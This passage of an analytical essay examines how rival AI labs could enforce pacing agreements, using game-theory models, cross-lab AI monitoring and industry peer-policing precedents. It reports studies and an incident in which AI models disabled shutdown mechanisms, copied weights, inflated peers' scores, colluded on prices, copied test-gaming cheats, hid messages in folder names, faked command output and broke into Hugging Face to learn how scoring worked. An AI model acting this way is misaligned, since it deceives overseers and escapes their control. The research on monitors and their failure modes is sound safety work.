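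Rerunning training work and reading code would require a neutral party. The companies could hire one together and share the cost of a secure cluster. Checking compliance would be easier than in the case Baker and colleagues describe, where a government, its chipmakers, its cloud companies and its AI developers might all work together to deceive an inspector. Nvidia has no obvious reason to help OpenAI fool Anthropic. But Google designs many of its own chips, so its competitors might want those checked independently.

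Other methods need a government, because only a government can make chipmakers hand over complete sales records, search a building for hidden chips, or protect an employee who reveals a trade secret to report a violation. A government can also punish lying. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally and can face criminal penalties for certifying false ones. A similar rule would make the signed statements about research more believable. Governments also have intelligence agencies that can detect violations, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies rather than through its own work.

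An agreement that included DeepSeek would need the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments, because no American company could demand to enter a data center in China. Inspectors would then have to account for the possibility of secret data centers and of chips that a government had tampered with. They might also find a right to inspect hard to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no country has done so since the convention took effect in 1997.

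## Would rivals punish a violation?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange. Inspectors could supply evidence of a violation, but somebody would then have to punish the violator, and competitors may have good reasons not to.

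### How late a discovery can come

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both developers race. Developers that compete month after month have another option. Each can pace for as long as the other does, and race once it discovers cheating. Suppose the monthly payoffs to a developer are:

- T = 5 if it cheats while the other complies
- R = 3 if both comply
- P = 1 if both race

Suppose also that a payoff next month is worth d = 0.9 times the same payoff now. If both comply forever, each gets

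R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d) = 30

If one cheats, and the other discovers this after k months and then races forever, the cheater gets T for k months and P from then on:

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what cheating gains each month, and the bottom is how far the cheater's payoff falls after discovery. Here the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the agreement survives a detection lag of six months but not seven.

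The answer depends heavily on how patient developers are. A developer with d at 0.9 is very impatient compared with most businesses, because it values a payoff a year away at only 28% of its full amount. With d at 0.98, the tolerable lag is 34 months. But a developer that expects AI to transform its industry within a year or two has little reason to care about profits in year three.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add a shared danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, so a longer lag lets a cheater build a bigger lead before the other responds. What lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger:

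- If the danger is low, they race however short the lag is.
- If it is moderate, they can keep pacing as long as the lag stays below a certain limit.
- If it is high, they can keep pacing with any lag, because racing doesn't pay even in secret.

The longest tolerable lag can be very sensitive to risk. Suppose the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. With the profit and discounting values that Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration, raising that risk by half, from 0.6 to 0.9 per unit of time, makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Danger has a similar effect in the simple formula. If it makes cheating worth less than complying, T is below R, and no lag is too long.

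### Why a runaway jump is the hardest case

The threat to race works only if the violator can still lose its lead. Suppose that in each month before discovery there is a chance q that the lead becomes permanent, perhaps because the violator's model has begun to improve its successors faster than anyone can copy them. The chance that rivals can still respond after k months is then (1 − q)ᵏ. If they can, the violator gets P from then on, and if they can't, it keeps T forever. Its total payoff, multiplied by (1 − d) to turn it into a monthly average, is

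T − [d(1 − q)]ᵏ(T − P)

Complying gives a monthly average of R, so the condition becomes

[d(1 − q)]ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

| Monthly chance that the lead becomes permanent (illustrative) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 5% | 4 months |
| 10% | 3 months |
| 20% | 2 months |
| 30% | 1 month |
| 50% | None |

The threat of a race is weakest against a runaway jump, the violation that people most want to prevent. Such a jump would also make successful cheating more valuable. If T were 20 instead of 5, rivals could tolerate a lag of only one month, even with no chance of a permanent lead. The distant future would also count for less, since a company about to pull far ahead cares little about how its competitors will treat it in three years.

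Outsiders faced long lags by these standards in 2026. OpenAI's training losses had been falling faster for about nine months before the company published them, which exceeds the limit in every row of the table. Nearly four months passed before METR could say publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, which would be short enough only if a permanent lead were quite unlikely. Neither company was breaking an agreement, and a company that was breaking one would have tried harder to hide it.

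Fudenberg and Koh's model is more reassuring about how large a lead a violator could gain, but it leaves out recursive self-improvement. Both firms in the model have the same top speed, so a violator that races in secret for three months gains at most three months of development. If its hidden model also speeds up its research, it gains more. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the detection lag by tracking models before deployment. If self-improvement is runaway, faster detection would help more than a larger penalty.

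### False alarms

The analysis so far assumes that rivals never accuse an innocent company. In practice, an unusually good model may come from cheating, a clever idea within the rules, or a lucky training run.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The members of their cartel see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that someone has secretly produced more or that customers bought less. The members therefore agree that any price below a certain level will start a price war of fixed length, after which they will cooperate again. Nobody cheats under this arrangement, so every price war is the result of weak demand. The members still have to fight these wars, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't start them.

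Even a small error rate causes frequent punishments. If five developers each face a 2% chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one within a year is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

If the first false alarm starts a permanent race, complying in the earlier example is worth about 20.7 instead of 30. Racing from the beginning is worth 10, so false alarms eliminate nearly half of the agreement's gain over racing.

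The developers could require two independent signs before acting. That would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but if each sign appears in 80% of real violations, both appear in only 64%. They could also race for a limited time, as Green and Porter's cartel does. In the earlier example, leaving aside the harm from false alarms, the race would need to last two months if the violation were discovered after one month, five months if it were discovered after three, and 21 months if it were discovered after six.

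The comparison with a cartel fails here. Companies can raise their prices again after a price war with little changed, but a five-month race leaves every developer with a more capable model and the knowledge of how to build it. If the agreement existed because more capable models were dangerous, a false alarm would cause some of the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What competitors could do to a violator

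Developers have milder sanctions than a race, but each has a cost for the company that uses it.

| Sanction | Cost to the violator | Cost to the company that imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | It loses its lead, if others can catch up | It gives up the safety that the agreement provided |
| Publicity | It may lose customers, recruits and investors | It loses credibility if it is wrong, and may frighten its own investors |
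| Withholding cooperation | It loses computing power, model access or safety information | It loses revenue and whatever the violator shared in return |
| Appeal to government | It may face restrictions or fines | Officials may restrict its own models too |

Publicity is the easiest punishment to use, but telling the public that a rival has secretly built a much better model may also impress the rival's customers. Accusing the rival of building a dangerous model would do more damage, though not only to the rival. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so an executive who convinced the public that a competitor's model was out of control might see their own company's shares fall as well.

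Withholding cooperation can be powerful when one company depends on another. Musk's company could quickly slow Anthropic by cutting off the data-center capacity it rents to Anthropic, but it would lose the rent and might be sued for breach of contract. Most developers don't depend on one another in this way, and if several agreed to cut off a violator, they would increase their antitrust risk.

Governments can impose the strongest penalties, but a company that asks for one can't control who else it affects. When U.S. officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, they restricted OpenAI's similar GPT-5.6 next. A developer that reports a rival only a few months ahead of it therefore risks restrictions on its own next model, which will be much like the rival's.

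### Leaving the punishment to others

A company free-rides on an agreement when it benefits from the others' restraint without holding back itself. Sanctions are supposed to stop this, but companies can free-ride on sanctions too, by leaving others to impose them. This is called the second-order free-rider problem.

Suppose five developers have an agreement and one of them cheats. Punishing the cheater would set the punisher back 2 units, and deterring future violations is worth 1.5 units to each of the four that complied, or 6 in total. The four would gain as a group if one of them acted, but whichever acted alone would have a net loss of 0.5, so each waits for the others.

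Making the sanction cheaper doesn't fully solve this. If it costs 1.2, each developer would rather act than let the violation pass, but would still prefer that somebody else did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. For n developers in identical positions, a cost c and a benefit b, the chance that nobody acts is

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

This is about 74% with four developers and 64% with two. A developer that knew it was the only one able to act would always do so. Additional rivals therefore make it more likely that someone notices a violation, but can make it less likely that anyone acts on it.

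The threat to resume racing doesn't have this problem. A developer that learns a competitor is racing usually wants to race anyway, so it doesn't need to be public-spirited to carry out the threat.

Punishment could be made automatic, so that no competitor would have to volunteer to impose it and it wouldn't require a race. Each developer could leave a large deposit with a neutral party, which would pay a violator's deposit to the others if an inspector confirmed the violation. But because the others would profit from that finding, they would have reason to accuse one another freely, and the inspector would need to be very hard to influence.

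*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han et al., 2021) compares punishments with rewards. In its model, developers choose between safe and fast development and tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. A safe developer can punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, but this also slows the safe developer. Punishment helps when fast development is dangerous, but it can hold back useful innovation when the danger is small. Rewarding safe developers avoids this over-regulation and in several cases makes development both safer and faster.

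A pacing agreement would need to reward compliance with something other than faster development, since its purpose is to slow development down. *The IAEA Solution* describes one possibility. In its model of competing powers, the one that is behind agrees not to pursue a risky technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the laggard cheats, the leader can stop sharing. This threat is unusually credible because the leader loses little by withholding a discovery. But it would do nothing about a leader that cheats, and a capability jump is most likely to matter when the leader makes it.

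### How likely detection has to be

A company deciding whether to cheat also has to consider that rivals may never find out. Suppose cheating gains it g if nobody notices, and costs it F if somebody does. With a detection chance p, cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − p)g ≤ pF, or p ≥ g/(g + F)

If the gain from a violation is 1 and the penalty is 3, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. If the gain is $100 million, the chance of detection would have to be 99% for that fine to deter a violation.

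This formula assumes that a violator loses its gain when it is caught. A court can take away money, but it can't easily take away engineers' knowledge of how they trained a better model. If the violator pays the penalty but keeps the gain, deterrence requires p ≥ g/F. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, the chance of detection must be at least 33%. A penalty smaller than the gain doesn't deter a violation even if detection is certain.

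*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar threshold for a pause between two countries. In its main example, a country that secretly breaks the pause gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country responds in time, so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter it. Monitoring at that level would not reliably stop a violation, though, because a country that tried anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

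Economists study inspectors' incentives in inspection games. An inspector who always checked would waste money because the company would always comply, but if the inspector never checked, the company would cheat. In equilibrium, the inspector checks just often enough that the company gains nothing by cheating, and the company cheats just often enough to make checking worthwhile. If an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20 to the inspector, the company cheats 5% of the time.

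A bigger penalty doesn't lower that 5%, because the inspector responds by checking less. If the penalty rises from 3 to 9 while the gain stays at 1, the inspector needs to check only 10% of the time instead of 25%. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989. It depends on the inspector adjusting its effort to save money, as a competitor probably would. A neutral inspector with a fixed budget and a duty to check 30% of the time would deter cheating entirely in this example, which is another reason to use one even if rivals do the punishing.

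### When the threat is too dangerous to carry out

Gan also works out when a country that discovers cheating would carry out its threat to restart its own program. The threat is credible if the country could recover more by competing for control of the technology than it would lose through the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. In the main example, the country would recover 1.2 and lose 0.8, so the threat is credible.

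Gan then uses the risks from a more alarming scenario, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that discovered cheating would rather wait than race. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter a violation. But safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to race in response becomes credible after about six months.

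This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model great danger makes pacing easier, but the two models differ in what a violator gains and risks by racing alone. In Gan's example, sole control of the technology is worth four times as much as mere survival, and one country racing alone creates less danger than two. Cheating can therefore be tempting even when a two-sided race would be far too dangerous to be worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lone racer faces the same danger as two racers and gains only higher profits, so it restrains itself. Fear of catastrophe will restrain a company only if its executives believe that their own project could cause one. An executive who trusts their own safety team and distrusts everyone else's is closer to the violator in Gan's example.

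Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to enforce as it goes on, because both sides keep adding chips. At the start, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of mutual restraint it needs less than six, though the visible gap between them hasn't changed. With the costs in the main example, the costs of the agreement exceed its benefits after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months.

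Closely matched rivals have even less time. If the follower starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's model is about countries, and the exact dates depend on payoffs chosen for illustration. But the leading American developers are also close together, so they would probably face the same difficulty. Supporters of peer policing want rivals to stay close so that they can understand one another's models, but this also leaves a violator with a smaller gap to close.

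### When information makes a race more dangerous

Monitoring has helped in nearly all of these examples because rivals could use what they learned to enforce an agreement. Without an agreement, monitoring may make matters worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

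Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum skill | No team knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own skill, a weak team takes risks and a strong one is careful, so the winner is reckless only if both are weak. When each team also knows its rival's skill, the winner is reckless whenever their skill levels are close, even if both are high. The last row shows an exception. If the teams mind losing less and skill matters little, knowing the rival's skill as well makes the race safer than knowing only one's own.

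In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. A lead of 0.5 might win 95% of the time in a highly decisive race and 62% of the time in a less decisive one. They find that knowing a rival's capability increases the risk only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, it tends to reduce the risk, because a side that is far behind can see that cutting corners won't help.

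Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. Secrecy caused a different problem with long-range missiles. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proof, and the U.S. Air Force believed the United States was far behind, when in fact by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

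Recursive self-improvement would make a race more decisive, since a small lead could grow by itself. In this model, telling Google that Anthropic is barely ahead might then tempt Google to cut corners on safety. But the teams in such models choose their safety levels once and have no agreement to defend. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change their speed at any time, so information about their rivals lets them reward restraint and respond to cheating. Monitoring without an agreement about how to respond could therefore be worse than no monitoring.

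Experiments suggest that people take risks when they learn they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of what appears to be the same game. An unsafe choice moves a player's company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1, but adds to the chance that it will lose everything at the end. Two companies that always choose safe development can expect 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, they can expect 68 each if they avoid ruin, so they are worse off only if the chance of ruin is more than about 13%. Below that figure, there is no dilemma for an agreement to solve. The game also leaves out harm to the public, because a reckless company ruins only itself.

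### What survives a change of assumptions

Faster detection helps sustain an existing agreement in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models and in Gan's, though *Racing to Ruin* contains an important exception. In its model, firms can stop for good, and news that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. Each firm fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If news travels slowly, two sensible firms may agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for confirmation would take too long. If it travels somewhat faster, each is tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. If it travels very fast, a firm can safely stop first, since a sensible rival will soon follow.

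In one example, the danger is extreme and each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being sensible. If a unit of time is a year, stopping together is possible when the average delay is more than about 28 months, fails when it is between about 7 and 28 months, and usually happens when it is under 7 months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse for companies that distrust one another. This applies to agreeing on when to stop. Once companies have stopped, learning of a violation quickly still helps.

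The number of developers matters in most of the models, but for different reasons. Armstrong and colleagues generally find more danger with more teams, except in some cases where teams know only their own skill. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that developers verify each other in pairs without an outside judge, and notes that violations are easier to see when there are few developers. Five developers would need 10 such pairs, and ten developers would need 45. None of this addresses the objection that a few dominant companies could use an agreement against their customers.

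The claim that fear of catastrophe is enough to restrain developers is less well supported. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors deploy too early even if they count their own losses from a global disaster, because they ignore everyone else's. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. One variable in its model is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, and the countries have less reason to race when that difference is small.

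A large prize for the winner makes restraint harder under most of these assumptions, which suggests reducing the gain from cheating as well as punishing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes favoring agreements under which defecting first would least improve a side's chance of winning. A company that secretly broke a five-year pause might gain years of progress. If it broke a rule to wait 60 days before using each new model for research, it would gain at most 60 days' use of that model each time. That could still be valuable if the model was good enough at research, but rivals could deter it with a much smaller penalty.

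## Can AI systems from rival companies watch each other?

Companies may be reluctant to punish one another, but their AI systems could still do some of the monitoring. Under cross-lab monitoring, for example, Gemini might read the logs of Anthropic's AI agents. This could fail if Gemini has the same blind spots as Claude, judges a problem too leniently, or helps Claude hide it. Blind spots and leniency don't require disloyalty, and researchers have better evidence for them than for collusion between monitors.

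### Shared blind spots

Suppose Gemini and Grok each miss 10% of the violations in Claude's logs. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is much higher:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%

The second monitor then catches fewer than half of the violations that the first one missed, instead of nine in ten. Adding more monitors may barely help. If all monitors succeed or fail together in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, a third monitor lowers the share of violations missed to 5.05%, and adding more never lowers it below 5%.

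Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. They started from an older measure called error consistency. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, just by chance. The correlated monitors in the example would match on 91%, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

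(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The older measure counts any two wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, counts them as a match only if the models chose the same wrong answer, and it also accounts for each model's confidence.

They applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This is a problem for peer policing, which needs rivals good enough to understand each other's models. If the trend continues, more capable monitors will share more blind spots with the models they check.

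But these models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from finding violations in an agent's logs. The 0.5 in the example is an assumption, and the real correlation between today's Claude and Gemini as monitors could be much lower or higher. A developer could measure it by planting known violations in its own logs and comparing what each monitor missed.

### Judges that are too kind

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

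In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another company would avoid this family preference, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favored any model that made mistakes similar to their own, whichever company had built it. A judge can also be too harsh on an unfamiliar style, as when OpenAI's grading software misgraded Claude's indirect refusals in the 2025 cross-tests.

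A model might also protect another model on purpose. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, told models about their past interactions with another AI system and then gave them work that could lead to its shutdown. No instructions asked them to protect it, but all eight models tested, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, sometimes did, at rates of up to 99%. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied the other model's weights. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that inflated another model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Some pretended to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching.

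*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* later repeated part of the study with four models, but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected AI peers no more strongly than humans, which makes solidarity among machines a less likely explanation. They may have been reluctant to harm anyone they had worked with. Either motive would mislead a developer relying on the scores, but reluctance is easier to design around. The developer could use a monitor that has no history with the system it grades, and avoid telling the monitor what a low score will lead to.

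Models also differ in how they respond. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Mentioning a peer raised the rate at which GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown from 1% to 43%, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 2% to 83%. Across all the tests, the four models' behavior ranged from strategically overriding the decision to complying fully.

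None of this research directly tests models from rival companies. The standard peer-preservation scenarios take place at a fictional company, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude would cover for Gemini if Anthropic had asked it to find Gemini's faults. Researchers also study covert coordination between models, and *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) examines whether a model that comes across such coordination reports it.

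### Collusion without communication

The best evidence that competing AI systems can cooperate against outsiders comes from pricing experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and was told to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. The copies couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation.

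Prices still rose well above the competitive level. Under one set of instructions, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. A reminder that lower prices usually sell more units brought prices down, but not to the competitive level. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. When someone asked GPT-4 outright to help sellers form a cartel, it refused. Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2 in 2026. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them.

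Most of these experiments used copies of a single model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether mixing developers would help, using the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in markets of four firms. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. A firm that undercuts the others can earn 0.34, while their profits fall to 0.08. Lee measured collusion by how much of the possible gain from it the firms captured:

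collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

| Firms in the market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

A score of 0 usually means competition and 1 means monopoly profits. GPT's score is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because of competition.

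Mixing developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Collusion averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did with its own copies. The market with one of each model appeared to collude much less, but Lee tested seven mixtures, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number tested. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In that study, instructions not to collude made little difference, but outside enforcement reduced collusion.

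These agents did what their owners wanted, at the customers' expense. A monitor that kept quiet about a violation would be behaving differently, because it would be failing its owner. But mutual monitoring could come to resemble the pricing game. If Claude and Gemini graded each other every week and could see each other's reports, each might answer a harsh report with another, and both might settle on leniency.

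### How cheating spreads among agents

A monitor that works alongside other agents might also pick up their habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the problem, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

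When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Detecting the cheat was much easier than stopping its spread. A reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the cheaters. The cheat was almost always marked "rejected" in the record, but later agents could still see that it worked on the faulty test, and 59 of the 172 that saw it cheated as well.

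Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. A warning in the team's chat reduced cheating to 20% when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. Once the record showed that it had been, 82% cheated despite the same warning. If a monitor reports a violation only after a company has rewarded the agent for it, the report may therefore come too late to stop other agents from copying the violation.

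Vaid also put a single cheater into networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, none of it labeled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is the most encouraging result for monitoring across companies, because a model from a different developer resisted cheating that spread easily among OpenAI's models. But Claude may not always be more resistant. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

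### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

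METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly took part.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, those on the board had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some broke into Hugging Face to look for clues. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but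 they joined because they thought the results would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR noticed were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

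This is weaker evidence about rivals' systems, because every agent METR identified came from OpenAI. About 95% ran on one internal model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often immediately understood very terse messages, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Claude might not have understood those messages as easily or been as willing to help.

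The investigation shows what can go wrong when a model monitors its own kind. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another Sol agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first account may have exaggerated the problem. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but couldn't rule it out.

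Claude, a rival's model, would have been a natural second reader because it would not have been judging copies of itself. It might still have been too charitable, and OpenAI would have had to let it read transcripts containing trade secrets that the company later redacted. But METR's staff could at least have used disagreements between Claude and Sol to choose which transcripts to read themselves.

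### What happens to Drexler's conditions

Drexler argued that designers can make collusion fragile by using many different systems with opposing goals and limiting what those systems remember, know and say to one another. The evidence best supports limiting memory. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A monitor that starts each case without a history is therefore less likely to carry over bad habits, and it can't reward another model for past leniency.

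Restricting communication helps too, but designers may overlook a channel. OpenAI's agents wrote messages in the names of folders. After their heavy use of the package store caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI switched to a clean copy, which erased an earlier message board. Agents were communicating through the new copy by July 8. The pricing agents needed no hidden channel, because each could see the others' prices. This supports Drexler's preference for one-off decisions that other systems can't observe.

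The evidence for using different systems is more mixed. Claude's refusal to copy the cheat is a good sign, but Goel and colleagues measured similar mistakes across models, and prices were high in Lee's Gemini and Claude markets. These results show that choosing systems from different developers doesn't guarantee that they will differ enough. The evidence for relying on opposing goals looks weaker still. The pricing agents' interests conflicted directly in every round, yet most kept prices high because they expected to meet again. Brin would also reward AIs for exposing one another, which these experiments did not try.

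Simply adding more agents does little against shared blind spots, and in a large group more agents can see and copy a cheat. Drexler hoped that one dissenter could defeat a plot, but refusing to take part is not enough. In comments on a forum copy of the *Brief independent investigation*, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had judged the attack malicious and declined to join. The attack went ahead without that agent. A monitor needs a way to alert someone outside the group who can intervene.

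Withholding information from AI systems can even backfire. OpenAI's agents weren't told how their work would be scored, and many of them attacked Hugging Face to find out.

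## How peer policing has worked in other industries

The nuclear power, chemical and accounting industries all set up systems to police their own members after accidents or scandals turned the public against them. This is the usual pattern, according to Nash, who surveyed trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that people considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. One system greatly improved safety, while another produced a favorable report on a firm that was about to collapse.

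### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By the end of that year the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO inspects each plant about every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people, some of them on loan from other utilities, spends roughly two weeks at the plant, watching the staff work and interviewing them.
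2. The team compares what it saw with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum.
3. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and goes over the problems with the utility's chief executive.

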